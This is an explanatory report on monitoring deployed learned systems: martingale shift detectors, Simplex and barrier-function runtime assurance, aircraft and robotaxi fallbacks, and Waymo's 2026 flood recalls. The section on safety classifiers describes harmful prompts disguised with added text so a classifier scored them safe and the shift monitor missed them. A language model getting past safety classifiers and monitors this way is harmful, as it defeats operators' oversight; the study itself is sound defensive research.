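Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out exactly how reusing the same reference data affects the ranks. The n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. If N of the first t − 1 inputs fell into a particular gap and there has been no shift, the chance that the next one falls there is

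(1 + N) / (n + t)

Four reference scores create five gaps, so the first input's score has a 1 in 5 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, the chance for the second input rises to 2 in 6, because the top gap is then more likely to be wide. The bettor bets against these changing probabilities instead of a uniform distribution, which makes the game fair again.

Kuang and Xia tested the method on a stream of CIFAR-10 photographs that were severely corrupted, for example by noise or blur, from the first image. They used the entropy of a classifier's prediction as the score and limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The table shows how many corrupted images it took for 80% of runs to raise an alarm.

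| Reference images | Predictive ranks | Growing reference data | Fixed reference data with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These reference sets are very small. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, predictive ranks needed only 10% to 23% fewer inputs than the taxed method. A fleet with millions of recorded scenes would gain little overall, but it might gain more in narrow conditions for which it has only a few dozen scenes, such as heavy rain at midnight.

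A small reference set also limits what any method can detect without assumptions about the distribution, because even an endless stream of new data adds no information about the old conditions. By a formula that Kuang and Xia derive, such a monitor with 20 reference scores and a 5% false-alarm limit has at most a 72% chance of ever detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed scores.

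Detection also depends on what the monitor bets on. When simulated scores became more spread out but kept the same average, bets on higher or lower ranks almost never detected the change within 1,000 inputs, while bets on ranks far from the middle nearly always did. Splitting the stake between the two kinds of bet lets the monitor detect changes in either average or spread, and at worst halves the wealth compared with placing the whole stake on the better bet.

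Even with fixed reference data, detection can still be slow when a shift comes late. Liu, Prinster and Orabona found that the median delay of the taxed method grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary inputs. Their version, which restarts the bets with a shared stake, detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 inputs two to five times faster than earlier methods.

### A test on safety classifiers

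*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors on four classifiers that score prompts sent to a language model so that its operator can block harmful ones. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The main monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Ville's inequality does not cover this monitor, so Leong set its threshold by running it on 50 streams without a shift.

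The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other runs, the alarm came before the shift, or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream that had no shift. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay for valid detections was 39.7 prompts. The average ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and shift, so a delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay on another.

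False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. Each stream was 500 prompts long, so even 2% means about one false alarm per 25,000 prompts, which a busy service could receive within minutes. The true rates may be higher, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds. On a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

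The delays were measured on an easy problem, in which the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the window monitor detected the shift in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the prompts had changed. A CUSUM chart reached the same detection rate when 4% had changed, after about 930 prompts. However, on the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run and hardly changed in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how well CUSUM works on such traffic.

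Leong also used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of their scores looked just like those of harmless prompts.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A monitor can raise an alarm at a harmless shift, as with the mixed traffic, or miss a harmful one, as with the disguised prompts. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested standard conformal martingales on a change in class frequencies that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The martingales detected the change in only a small fraction of the 50 runs, even when it came after some ordinary data. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose tracking the model's errors directly.

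*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses martingales designed to ignore harmless shifts. The main martingale uses the model's error on each input as the score. A second martingale uses only the inputs, and when its wealth passes a threshold, the main one starts to weight its reference data by how much more or less common each kind of input has become. In the rain example, a rainy reference scene would get a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and a clear one 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81. If the model's errors within each condition have not changed, the weighted p-values are uniform again and the bettor gains nothing. WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

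An alarm from the main martingale then means the weighting has failed. If the second martingale has also risen, Prinster and colleagues attribute the failure to inputs that differ too much from the reference data. Otherwise, they attribute it to a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. This rule would misdiagnose a change in that relation if the inputs changed at the same time.

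On data from a US survey of medical spending, WATCH avoided the needless alarms that standard martingales raised after a shift that left the model's prediction intervals at least as reliable as before. When the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs changed, the standard martingale raised an alarm at even the mildest level, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe, with 70% of the images altered.

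They also changed the relation between inputs and correct answers in three data sets, and compared the average detection delay, in inputs, with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's error-tracking method. One pair of columns uses a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the other uses an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Error tracking, run length |
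|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rental | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times faster than error tracking. Under the run-length criterion, its advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. Standard martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's benefit over them is fewer needless alarms. The stronger limit on false alarms lengthened WATCH's detection delay by only 13% to 22%.

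### When correct answers arrive late or never

WATCH needs the correct answer for every input because its main score is the model's error. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that correct answers are often unavailable in operation. Engineers therefore use changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions as a proxy for its performance.

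Such a proxy can be very fast. In the rain example, a bettor who knew the old and new shares of heavy rain would have

D = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43

and would reach a wealth of 100 after about ln(100)/0.43 ≈ 11 scenes. Over the same shift, the failure rate rises from about 2 to 20.8 per million scenes. A bettor who waited for the failures themselves would need about 150,000 scenes, and the fleet would have failed about three times by then.

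The alarm after 11 scenes shows that there is more rain, but not how dangerous the rain is. Engineers can get the new overall failure rate by reweighting the old rate for each condition, but they need correct answers to check that those rates still hold.

This check can still use answers that arrive late, but the wait adds to the detection delay. Sometimes the wait is short, as when a car predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds and checks the prediction two seconds later. For other tasks, people can label a random sample of the inputs. If a component's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, D is about 0.041, and detection takes about 110 labelled inputs. If people label one scene in 1,000, about 110,000 scenes pass before detection. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the inputs that set off an alarm would miss mistakes like those on the disguised prompts.

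If a monitor never receives correct answers, it cannot detect some harmful shifts from the data. In the earlier example of the unmarked bus lane, the images have the same distribution as before the change, and so does every score a monitor could calculate from them. The operator would have to learn of the change another way, such as from the city's announcement or the first fine.

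## Can a simple verified controller keep a learned one safe?

A monitor that needs a hundred inputs to detect a shift is too slow if the first bad command causes a crash, and it may never detect a change like the unmarked bus lane. In runtime assurance, a monitor can override a complex controller, or hand over to a simpler, better-verified one, whenever a command would be dangerous. This monitor doesn't need to detect the shift, because it responds to dangerous commands whatever their cause.

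### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system but is too complex to verify. Here it is the learned controller.
- The backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
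- The decision module checks each command from the high-performance controller. It passes the command on if the backup could still recover from the resulting state, and otherwise puts the backup in charge.

A state is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A system can be safe now but in an unrecoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

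In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program is too complicated to verify, while a slow one is proven correct. A computer can run the fast program, check that the list is in order, and use the slow program if it isn't. It must also stop the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items. A control command is harder to check because often nobody can say whether it is correct. The decision module therefore checks only whether the command leaves the system in a recoverable state.

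This approach was originally meant to let factories install new control software without shutting down. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

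Sha also points to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### Why the learned controller needs no proof

Let R be the set of recoverable states, and suppose that the system starts in R. At each step, if the learned controller's command would keep the system in R, the decision module passes it on. Otherwise, the backup acts, and engineers have proved that the backup keeps the system in R. By induction, the system never leaves R.

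The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so the controller could be well trained, badly trained or random. Its inputs can also shift without affecting the proof, as long as the other parts still work as assumed. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage over a road-test record, which may lose much of its value after each software update.

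The alternative is to prove properties of the learned controller itself. One standard method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever the controller moves the system towards its target. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such functions are not easy to find for systems with learned controllers.

The proof still depends on the rest of the system. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup, the backup must run on time, and it must work correctly under the faults engineers have assumed. A learned controller that used all the processor time could keep even a perfect backup from running on time, so the backup needs priority. The decision module also needs accurate information about the system's state, and the model of how the system moves has to be right.

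The guarantee covers only the property that defines R. If that property is "do not hit the obstacle ahead", the learned controller can still drive through a red light or refuse to move. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

A calculation shows why that confidence matters. Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the protection fails on one such command in 10,000. Accidents then happen once in 10 million hours on average. If a distribution shift makes dangerous commands a hundred times as frequent, accidents happen once in 100,000 hours, even though the protection is as reliable as before. The shift would not affect the accident rate only if the protection never failed. However, a failure rate of one in 10,000 is modest enough to support by testing, especially as testers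 can create dangerous commands deliberately.

### Braking on dry and wet roads

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, that the backup can brake at a rate a, and that the brakes take a time τ to respond. The car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s² on a dry road, this is

10 × 0.5 + 100/10 = 15 metres

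The backup must therefore take over at least 15 metres from the obstacle. If the decision module checks only ten times a second, the car can travel another metre between checks, so the threshold has to be 16 metres. The threshold falls quickly as the car slows. At 2 m/s it is only 1.4 metres, so the rule still allows the car to creep up to a parking space.

On a wet surface that allows braking of only 2.5 m/s², the distance becomes

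10 × 0.5 + 100/5 = 25 metres

A decision module verified for dry roads would still wait until 15 metres. The car would travel 5 metres before the brakes responded and then brake over the remaining 10, hitting the obstacle at

√(100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10) ≈ 7 m/s

or about 25 kilometres per hour. The software did exactly what its designers had proved it would do, but the proof assumed a dry road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, make a similar point about physical failures, which can change how a system moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

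Engineers could always assume a wet road and switch to the backup at 25 metres. This would reduce performance on dry roads, where the backup would often intervene 10 metres too early. They could instead adjust the threshold to the road surface, but that requires knowing the surface before the emergency. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² feels the same on both roads, so ordinary driving may not reveal that hard braking has become half as effective.

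Runtime assurance has made the problem of distribution shift much smaller here, but hasn't removed it. The safety of the braking rule depends on a few physical quantities, and engineers can give each a worst-case value, which they can't do for every image a camera might produce.

### Changing commands as little as possible

Simplex either passes a command on unchanged or rejects it completely. A filter built with a control barrier function instead corrects a command only as much as safety requires.

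The engineer chooses a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For the car, ignoring the delay, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. The filter then requires every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If the inequality always holds, h can never fall faster than h(0) × exp(−αt), which never reaches zero.

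Many machines follow an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command. This is also the model in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The filter picks the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the learned controller's command. Since u appears only linearly in the inequality, a computer can usually find this command very quickly.

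In the car, u is the acceleration, with negative values for braking, and the inequality works out as

u ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

With a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands a constant speed, the filter does not intervene until 30 metres and then brakes, gently at first. Without a delay, Simplex would allow any command until about 10 metres and then brake fully.

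A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 2, it lets the car hold its speed until 15 metres remain. That is too late on the wet road, where the car needs 20 metres to stop even without a delay. With α = 0.5, the car brakes early enough to stop on the wet road as well, but the proof for dry roads doesn't guarantee this.

The guarantee has several conditions. The system must start with h at or above zero, the filter must receive the true state, and the equation of motion must be correct. The filter must also update quickly enough for the inequality to hold between updates. Finally, some possible command must always satisfy the inequality. In the car, full braking always does. But if the engineer had set h equal to the distance d, then dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain u, so no command could immediately restore the inequality. For a machine with many joints or changing loads,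 finding a suitable h can be the hardest part.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to a human pilot. The pilot is the unverified controller, and the backup rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and his aircraft went into a dive. It fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

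The Auto GCAS rescue shows that the whole system can work in a real emergency. To estimate its probability of failure, we would need to count all the emergencies in which it should have acted, including any in which it didn't. Auto GCAS has an easier task than many monitors for learned components, because mountains don't move and engineers can store their heights on a map.

The most studied example of a learned component in aviation is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A handwritten controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay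 within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Darren Cofer and colleagues added runtime assurance to a learned taxiing system in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). They used several kinds of monitor and demonstrated that runtime assurance could keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. Cofer's group later reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

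The taxiing design followed ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. Under the standard, developers surround such a function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They must assure these parts to the level required for the hazard, but they don't have to assure the complex function to that level.

### When the monitor relies on the same camera

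In TaxiNet, a learned network estimates the aircraft's position, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer. The main objection to runtime assurance for learned systems is that the safety monitor and its backup can depend on the same faulty estimate. If the network places the aircraft 0.3 metres from the centreline when it is really 2 metres away, a monitor that uses this estimate will not detect the error, and its backup would also steer by the wrong position.

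Ordinary conditions cause such errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that TaxiNet learned from a finite set of images, while light, weather and camera imperfections vary in operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or invisible runway markings among the possible causes of an aircraft straying from the line.

The induction argument fails here because it requires the decision module to have the correct state. The earlier accident calculation also fails. It multiplied the rate of dangerous commands by the chance that the protection fails, which is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when bad perception caused the command. If one misread image causes both the dangerous command and the missed alarm, the protection may fail in nearly every such case.

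One solution is to give the monitor its own sensor. Radar can measure the distance to a car ahead without a neural network, and satellite positioning with an airport map could check an aircraft's distance from the centreline. This is probably the best solution where such a sensor exists. But engineers often use learned perception because no simple sensor can do the job. A monitor with radar can enforce the braking rule for solid objects, but it can't determine whether a pedestrian is about to step off the pavement or whether a lane is now for buses only.

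### Allowing for perception errors

A monitor can also rely on learned perception and allow for its errors. Suppose that the car's network may overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to 2 metres and underestimate the car's speed relative to it by up to 1 m/s. When the network reports 10 m/s, the true speed could be 11 m/s, and the backup should take over at a reported distance of

11 × 0.5 + 121/10 + 2 = 19.6 metres

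instead of 15.

The 2 metres is hard to justify. Suppose engineers measure the network's distance error on 999 frames and take the largest as the bound. If a new frame is exchangeable with those 999, its error has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that bound. At ten frames a second, that could still mean one violation every 100 seconds on average, and after a shift the 1 in 1,000 limit no longer holds. An obstacle that the network misses completely is worse, because there is no reported distance to correct.

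Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose treating such bounds as contracts. They recommend a Simplex arrangement around learned controllers, but acknowledge that sensor noise and distribution shift also affect the descriptions of the world that monitors use. They therefore argue that a perception component should come with the conditions under which its error bound holds, and should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to detect that the conditions have failed, which raises the same difficulties as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

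*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates risk when it can't observe the true state. In one example, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only the vehicles' perceived positions. It uses a hidden Markov model to estimate the risk of a collision. The model describes how the true state changes from step to step and how likely each observation is in each state.

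An ordinary model of this kind has a single value for each probability, and Skurka and colleagues replace it with a range. Suppose that the chance of a vehicle being on the runway is somewhere between 1% and 5%. The camera reports a clear runway 95% of the time when it is clear and 10% of the time when it isn't. After one report of a clear runway, the chance that a vehicle is there is at most

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55%

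With 1% in place of 5%, the answer would be about 0.11%. A cautious monitor uses the higher figure.

The ranges come from simulated runs and narrow as data accumulate. In a simple case, a range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and the method gives this starting range the weight of ten observations. If the system then visits a state 90 times and moves on to a particular next state nine times, the new limits are

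(10 × 0.01 + 9)/100 ≈ 0.09 and (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100 ≈ 0.19

After only five visits and one such move, the range would still run from 0.07 to 0.73, so the monitor remains conservative in rare situations.

In a benchmark where one robot tracks another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, compared with an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. The model with ranges almost always overestimated the risk. In a larger version of the benchmark, the model with ranges took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while the ordinary model took 1.8. The largest benchmark, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

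All of these tests used mathematical models, not physical machines. The guarantee of caution holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge on the true values with unlimited data from the same system, but this proof doesn't cover a camera that gets worse after training. When they withheld some state variables from the learner in a snakes-and-ladders benchmark, even the model with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk.

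### Monitors that test their own assumptions

A monitor can also check whether the proof it relies on still fits the system's behaviour. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for barrier certificates, which apply to systems with random disturbances and a fixed controller. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

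- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- While the system is in a safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

By Ville's inequality, a system that starts where B is 0.05 then has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. For complex systems, engineers may train a neural network to serve as B. The third condition can then be false where training data were sparse, and it can become false everywhere if the system's dynamics change.

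Cao and colleagues' monitor bets that B will rise, much as the martingales in the previous section bet against a uniform distribution. If B changes by δ in one step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

1 + λδ

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen beforehand. The monitor can't expect to profit while the third condition holds, so a high wealth is evidence against the certificate.

The largest bet that Cao and colleagues allow is λ = 1/B. If a monitor always bets this much, its wealth equals B's current value divided by its starting value. If B falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then climbs to 0.5, the monitor's wealth ends at 2.5. A monitor that bet nothing while B fell and the maximum while it climbed would have reached 10, which is enough to raise an alarm with a 10% limit on false alarms. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bets to recent changes in B and stop betting while it is falling.

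They tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They introduced six faults, including rotated movement commands and a constant push on the hand, and ran each of three tasks ten times per fault. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. The results with the stop depended on how much evidence an alarm required at different points in a run:

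| Wealth needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from about 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Rises from about 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |

The best result came with a much weaker guarantee, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. In some of the remaining 19 runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The stop also did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in 12 faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it. Cao and colleagues do not say in their main text whether the arm was physical or simulated, so the result is weaker evidence than a confirmed hardware test.

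An alarm means that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict an accident. In one simulated system with added noise, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. Stopping the system at every alarm would have lost nearly half the runs with no gain in safety.

This kind of monitor is best suited to changes like the wet road, where the system no longer moves as the proof assumes. It helps much less when perception is wrong, because it calculates B from the observed state. If a camera network places the arm 10 centimetres from its true position in every frame, B may look normal while the arm crosses the boundary. Cao and colleagues leave partly observable systems to future work.

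## What should a system do when it cannot rely on its learned components?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does when it stops relying on its normal controller. Cao and colleagues' robot arm locked its joints, which is often good enough for an arm on a fixed base. A car in the fast lane of a motorway or a drone over a town can't simply freeze, so engineers have to work out in advance what each will do and how much time it has.

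### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state in which it can do little harm, usually by giving up its function. Train brakes are an old example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps them released, so a burst pipe applies them and the train stops.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, though perhaps less well. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because an aircraft in mid-air has no safe state without them. This design is more expensive because the aircraft must carry spare equipment that can take over.

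Most driverless cars need both fail-safe and fail-operational behavior. A car can fail safe by stopping at the roadside, but its steering and brakes must keep working long enough to get it there. Graceful degradation is the planned stage in between, in which the car gives up functions or performance in steps while keeping the safety-critical functions.

### The minimal risk condition

In road vehicles, the end state is the minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

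The right kind of stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and turn on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might halt at once. ISO 23793-1 (2024) classifies these manoeuvres, from a straight stop to a stop on the shoulder, but does not cover how a vehicle detects that it needs one.

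The definition is loose about where the vehicle may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants to add a minimum requirement. He writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as level 4 on the usual scale of driving automation. A level 4 system handles its own fallback instead of relying on a person to take over, as a level 3 system does.

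Regulators have left part of this gap open. UN vehicle regulators adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a regulation-tracking website. That April, the engineering society SAE had noted in a comment, *ADS* (2026), that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop or require a report when a vehicle reached its end state (by then renamed the "mitigated risk condition") in such a place.

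### Degraded modes for one vehicle

A car usually has better options than an immediate stop. The table gives an invented sequence for a robotaxi.

| Mode | Trigger | What must still work | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Rain cuts the range at which the car detects objects to below 80 m | Forward radar or lidar, wheel-speed sensors, brakes | Range above 100 m for two minutes |
| Drop a function, such as lane changes to the left | Dirt blocks the left camera | Forward sensors, right camera, lane position | After cleaning, left camera agrees with lidar for five minutes |
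| Change route | Flood warning for a road ahead, or a report from another car | Satellite positioning, map, data link | A person confirms that the road is clear |
| Ask a remote person | Car is waiting at a junction whose signals it can't interpret | Cameras, data link, short-range obstacle sensors | An answer that passes the car's own collision checks, or 30 seconds without one, after which it pulls over |
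| Stop | Loss of something the current mode needs, with no milder mode available | Brakes, steering, short-range obstacle sensors, backup power | Inspection, then restart by an authorised person |

Slowing down lets the backup controller recover from many more situations. On the wet road in the earlier braking example, halving the car's speed from 10 m/s to 5 m/s cuts its stopping distance by more than half, from 25 metres to 7.5 metres.

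The condition for leaving the first mode is stricter than the condition for entering it. If both were a detection range of 80 metres, a car whose range hovered around that value would keep speeding up and slowing down. The stop has to rely on as few parts as possible, because the car may need it when most of its other parts have failed. For example, the stop can't depend on remote help, because the car may have lost its data link.

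European law already has rules of this kind for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, with or without people inside, at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the car to go directly to its minimal risk condition when damage or misuse is recognised. The car may continue if it only appears to have left its operational design domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside. It can leave the minimal risk condition once a driver takes over manually.

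The reliability of a fallback needs its own evidence, and ordinary driving provides little because fallbacks are rare. If a car enters a fallback on one trip in 1,000, then three million trips include about 3,000 fallbacks. Even if none of them failed, the zero-failure bound would show only that the fallback fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. Testers can gather more evidence by triggering fallbacks on purpose, in rain and heavy traffic as well as on an empty track.

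### The time available

A fallback can only help if it finishes in time:

detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time < hazard time

The hazard time runs from the moment something goes wrong to the moment it could cause harm if nothing intervened. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, has a similar rule that uses the fault-tolerant time interval in place of the hazard time.

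Suppose a car's lane detection fails and the car starts to drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second with 1 metre to spare. The hazard time is 2 seconds. A monitor needs three camera frames, at ten a second, to detect the fault, which takes 0.3 seconds. The computer then takes 0.2 seconds to choose a fallback, and the backup's correction takes hold after another 1.2 seconds. The total is 1.7 seconds, so the car stays in its lane. A monitor that waited for ten frames would raise fewer false alarms, but the total would be 2.4 seconds and the car would leave its lane.

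Shift monitors that need dozens of scenes to detect a change are useful only for slow hazards, such as a wet season that gradually makes a district more dangerous. The fallback for such hazards is to withdraw the fleet.

For braking, distance is easier to work with than time, because a braking car covers less ground each second. Let D be the distance at which a hazard first becomes visible. With the braking distance of v²/(2a) from the earlier example, the time left for detection, decision and the response of the brakes is

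(D − v²/(2a)) / v

Take a flooded stretch of road that becomes visible at 100 metres, and wet-road braking of 2.5 m/s². At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 m/s, the car has

(100 − 64) / 17.9 ≈ 2.0 seconds

At 25 miles per hour, it has 6.7 seconds. A rule such as "look again from closer up before deciding" could work well on a side street and fail on a faster road.

### The flooding recall

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The filing does not name the place or describe what happened next. According to Claims Journal (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek.

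The car had detected the danger but responded wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. Slowing down reduces the harm when speed itself is the hazard, as in the freeway construction zones that led to a later Waymo recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), but it does not make deep water safe to drive through.

The designers' choice to slow the car is understandable, because the water was only "potentially" impassable and depth is hard to judge from the surface. But a compromise between driving on and stopping is useful only if it reduces the harm in the bad case. Slowing down didn't do that, because the car needed to stop if the water was deep. In shallow water, it didn't need to slow down much.

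Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation with the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The filing describes no change in how the software responds once a car detects water. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report.

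The interim remedy depends on knowing about a flood before a car arrives. On 20 May, another unoccupied car got stuck on a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding came before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring also uses other inputs, but evidently they didn't keep the car away either. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. Weather limits can't prevent a car from reaching that kind of flood, so the car has to detect the water and stop.

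Accounts of the Atlanta incident differ on how well the car did this. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped," while Claims Journal reports that it drove on a flooded road and got stuck. A passenger in another car told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. A car therefore needs to check the place where a minimal risk manoeuvre will end, and in a flood it may have to do so with the same sensors that performed poorly on the road.

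### Safety and availability

After the storm, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, as it had already done in San Antonio. While they lasted, the suspensions removed the danger from its cars in both cities but also reduced availability, the share of time in which a system can do its job, to zero.

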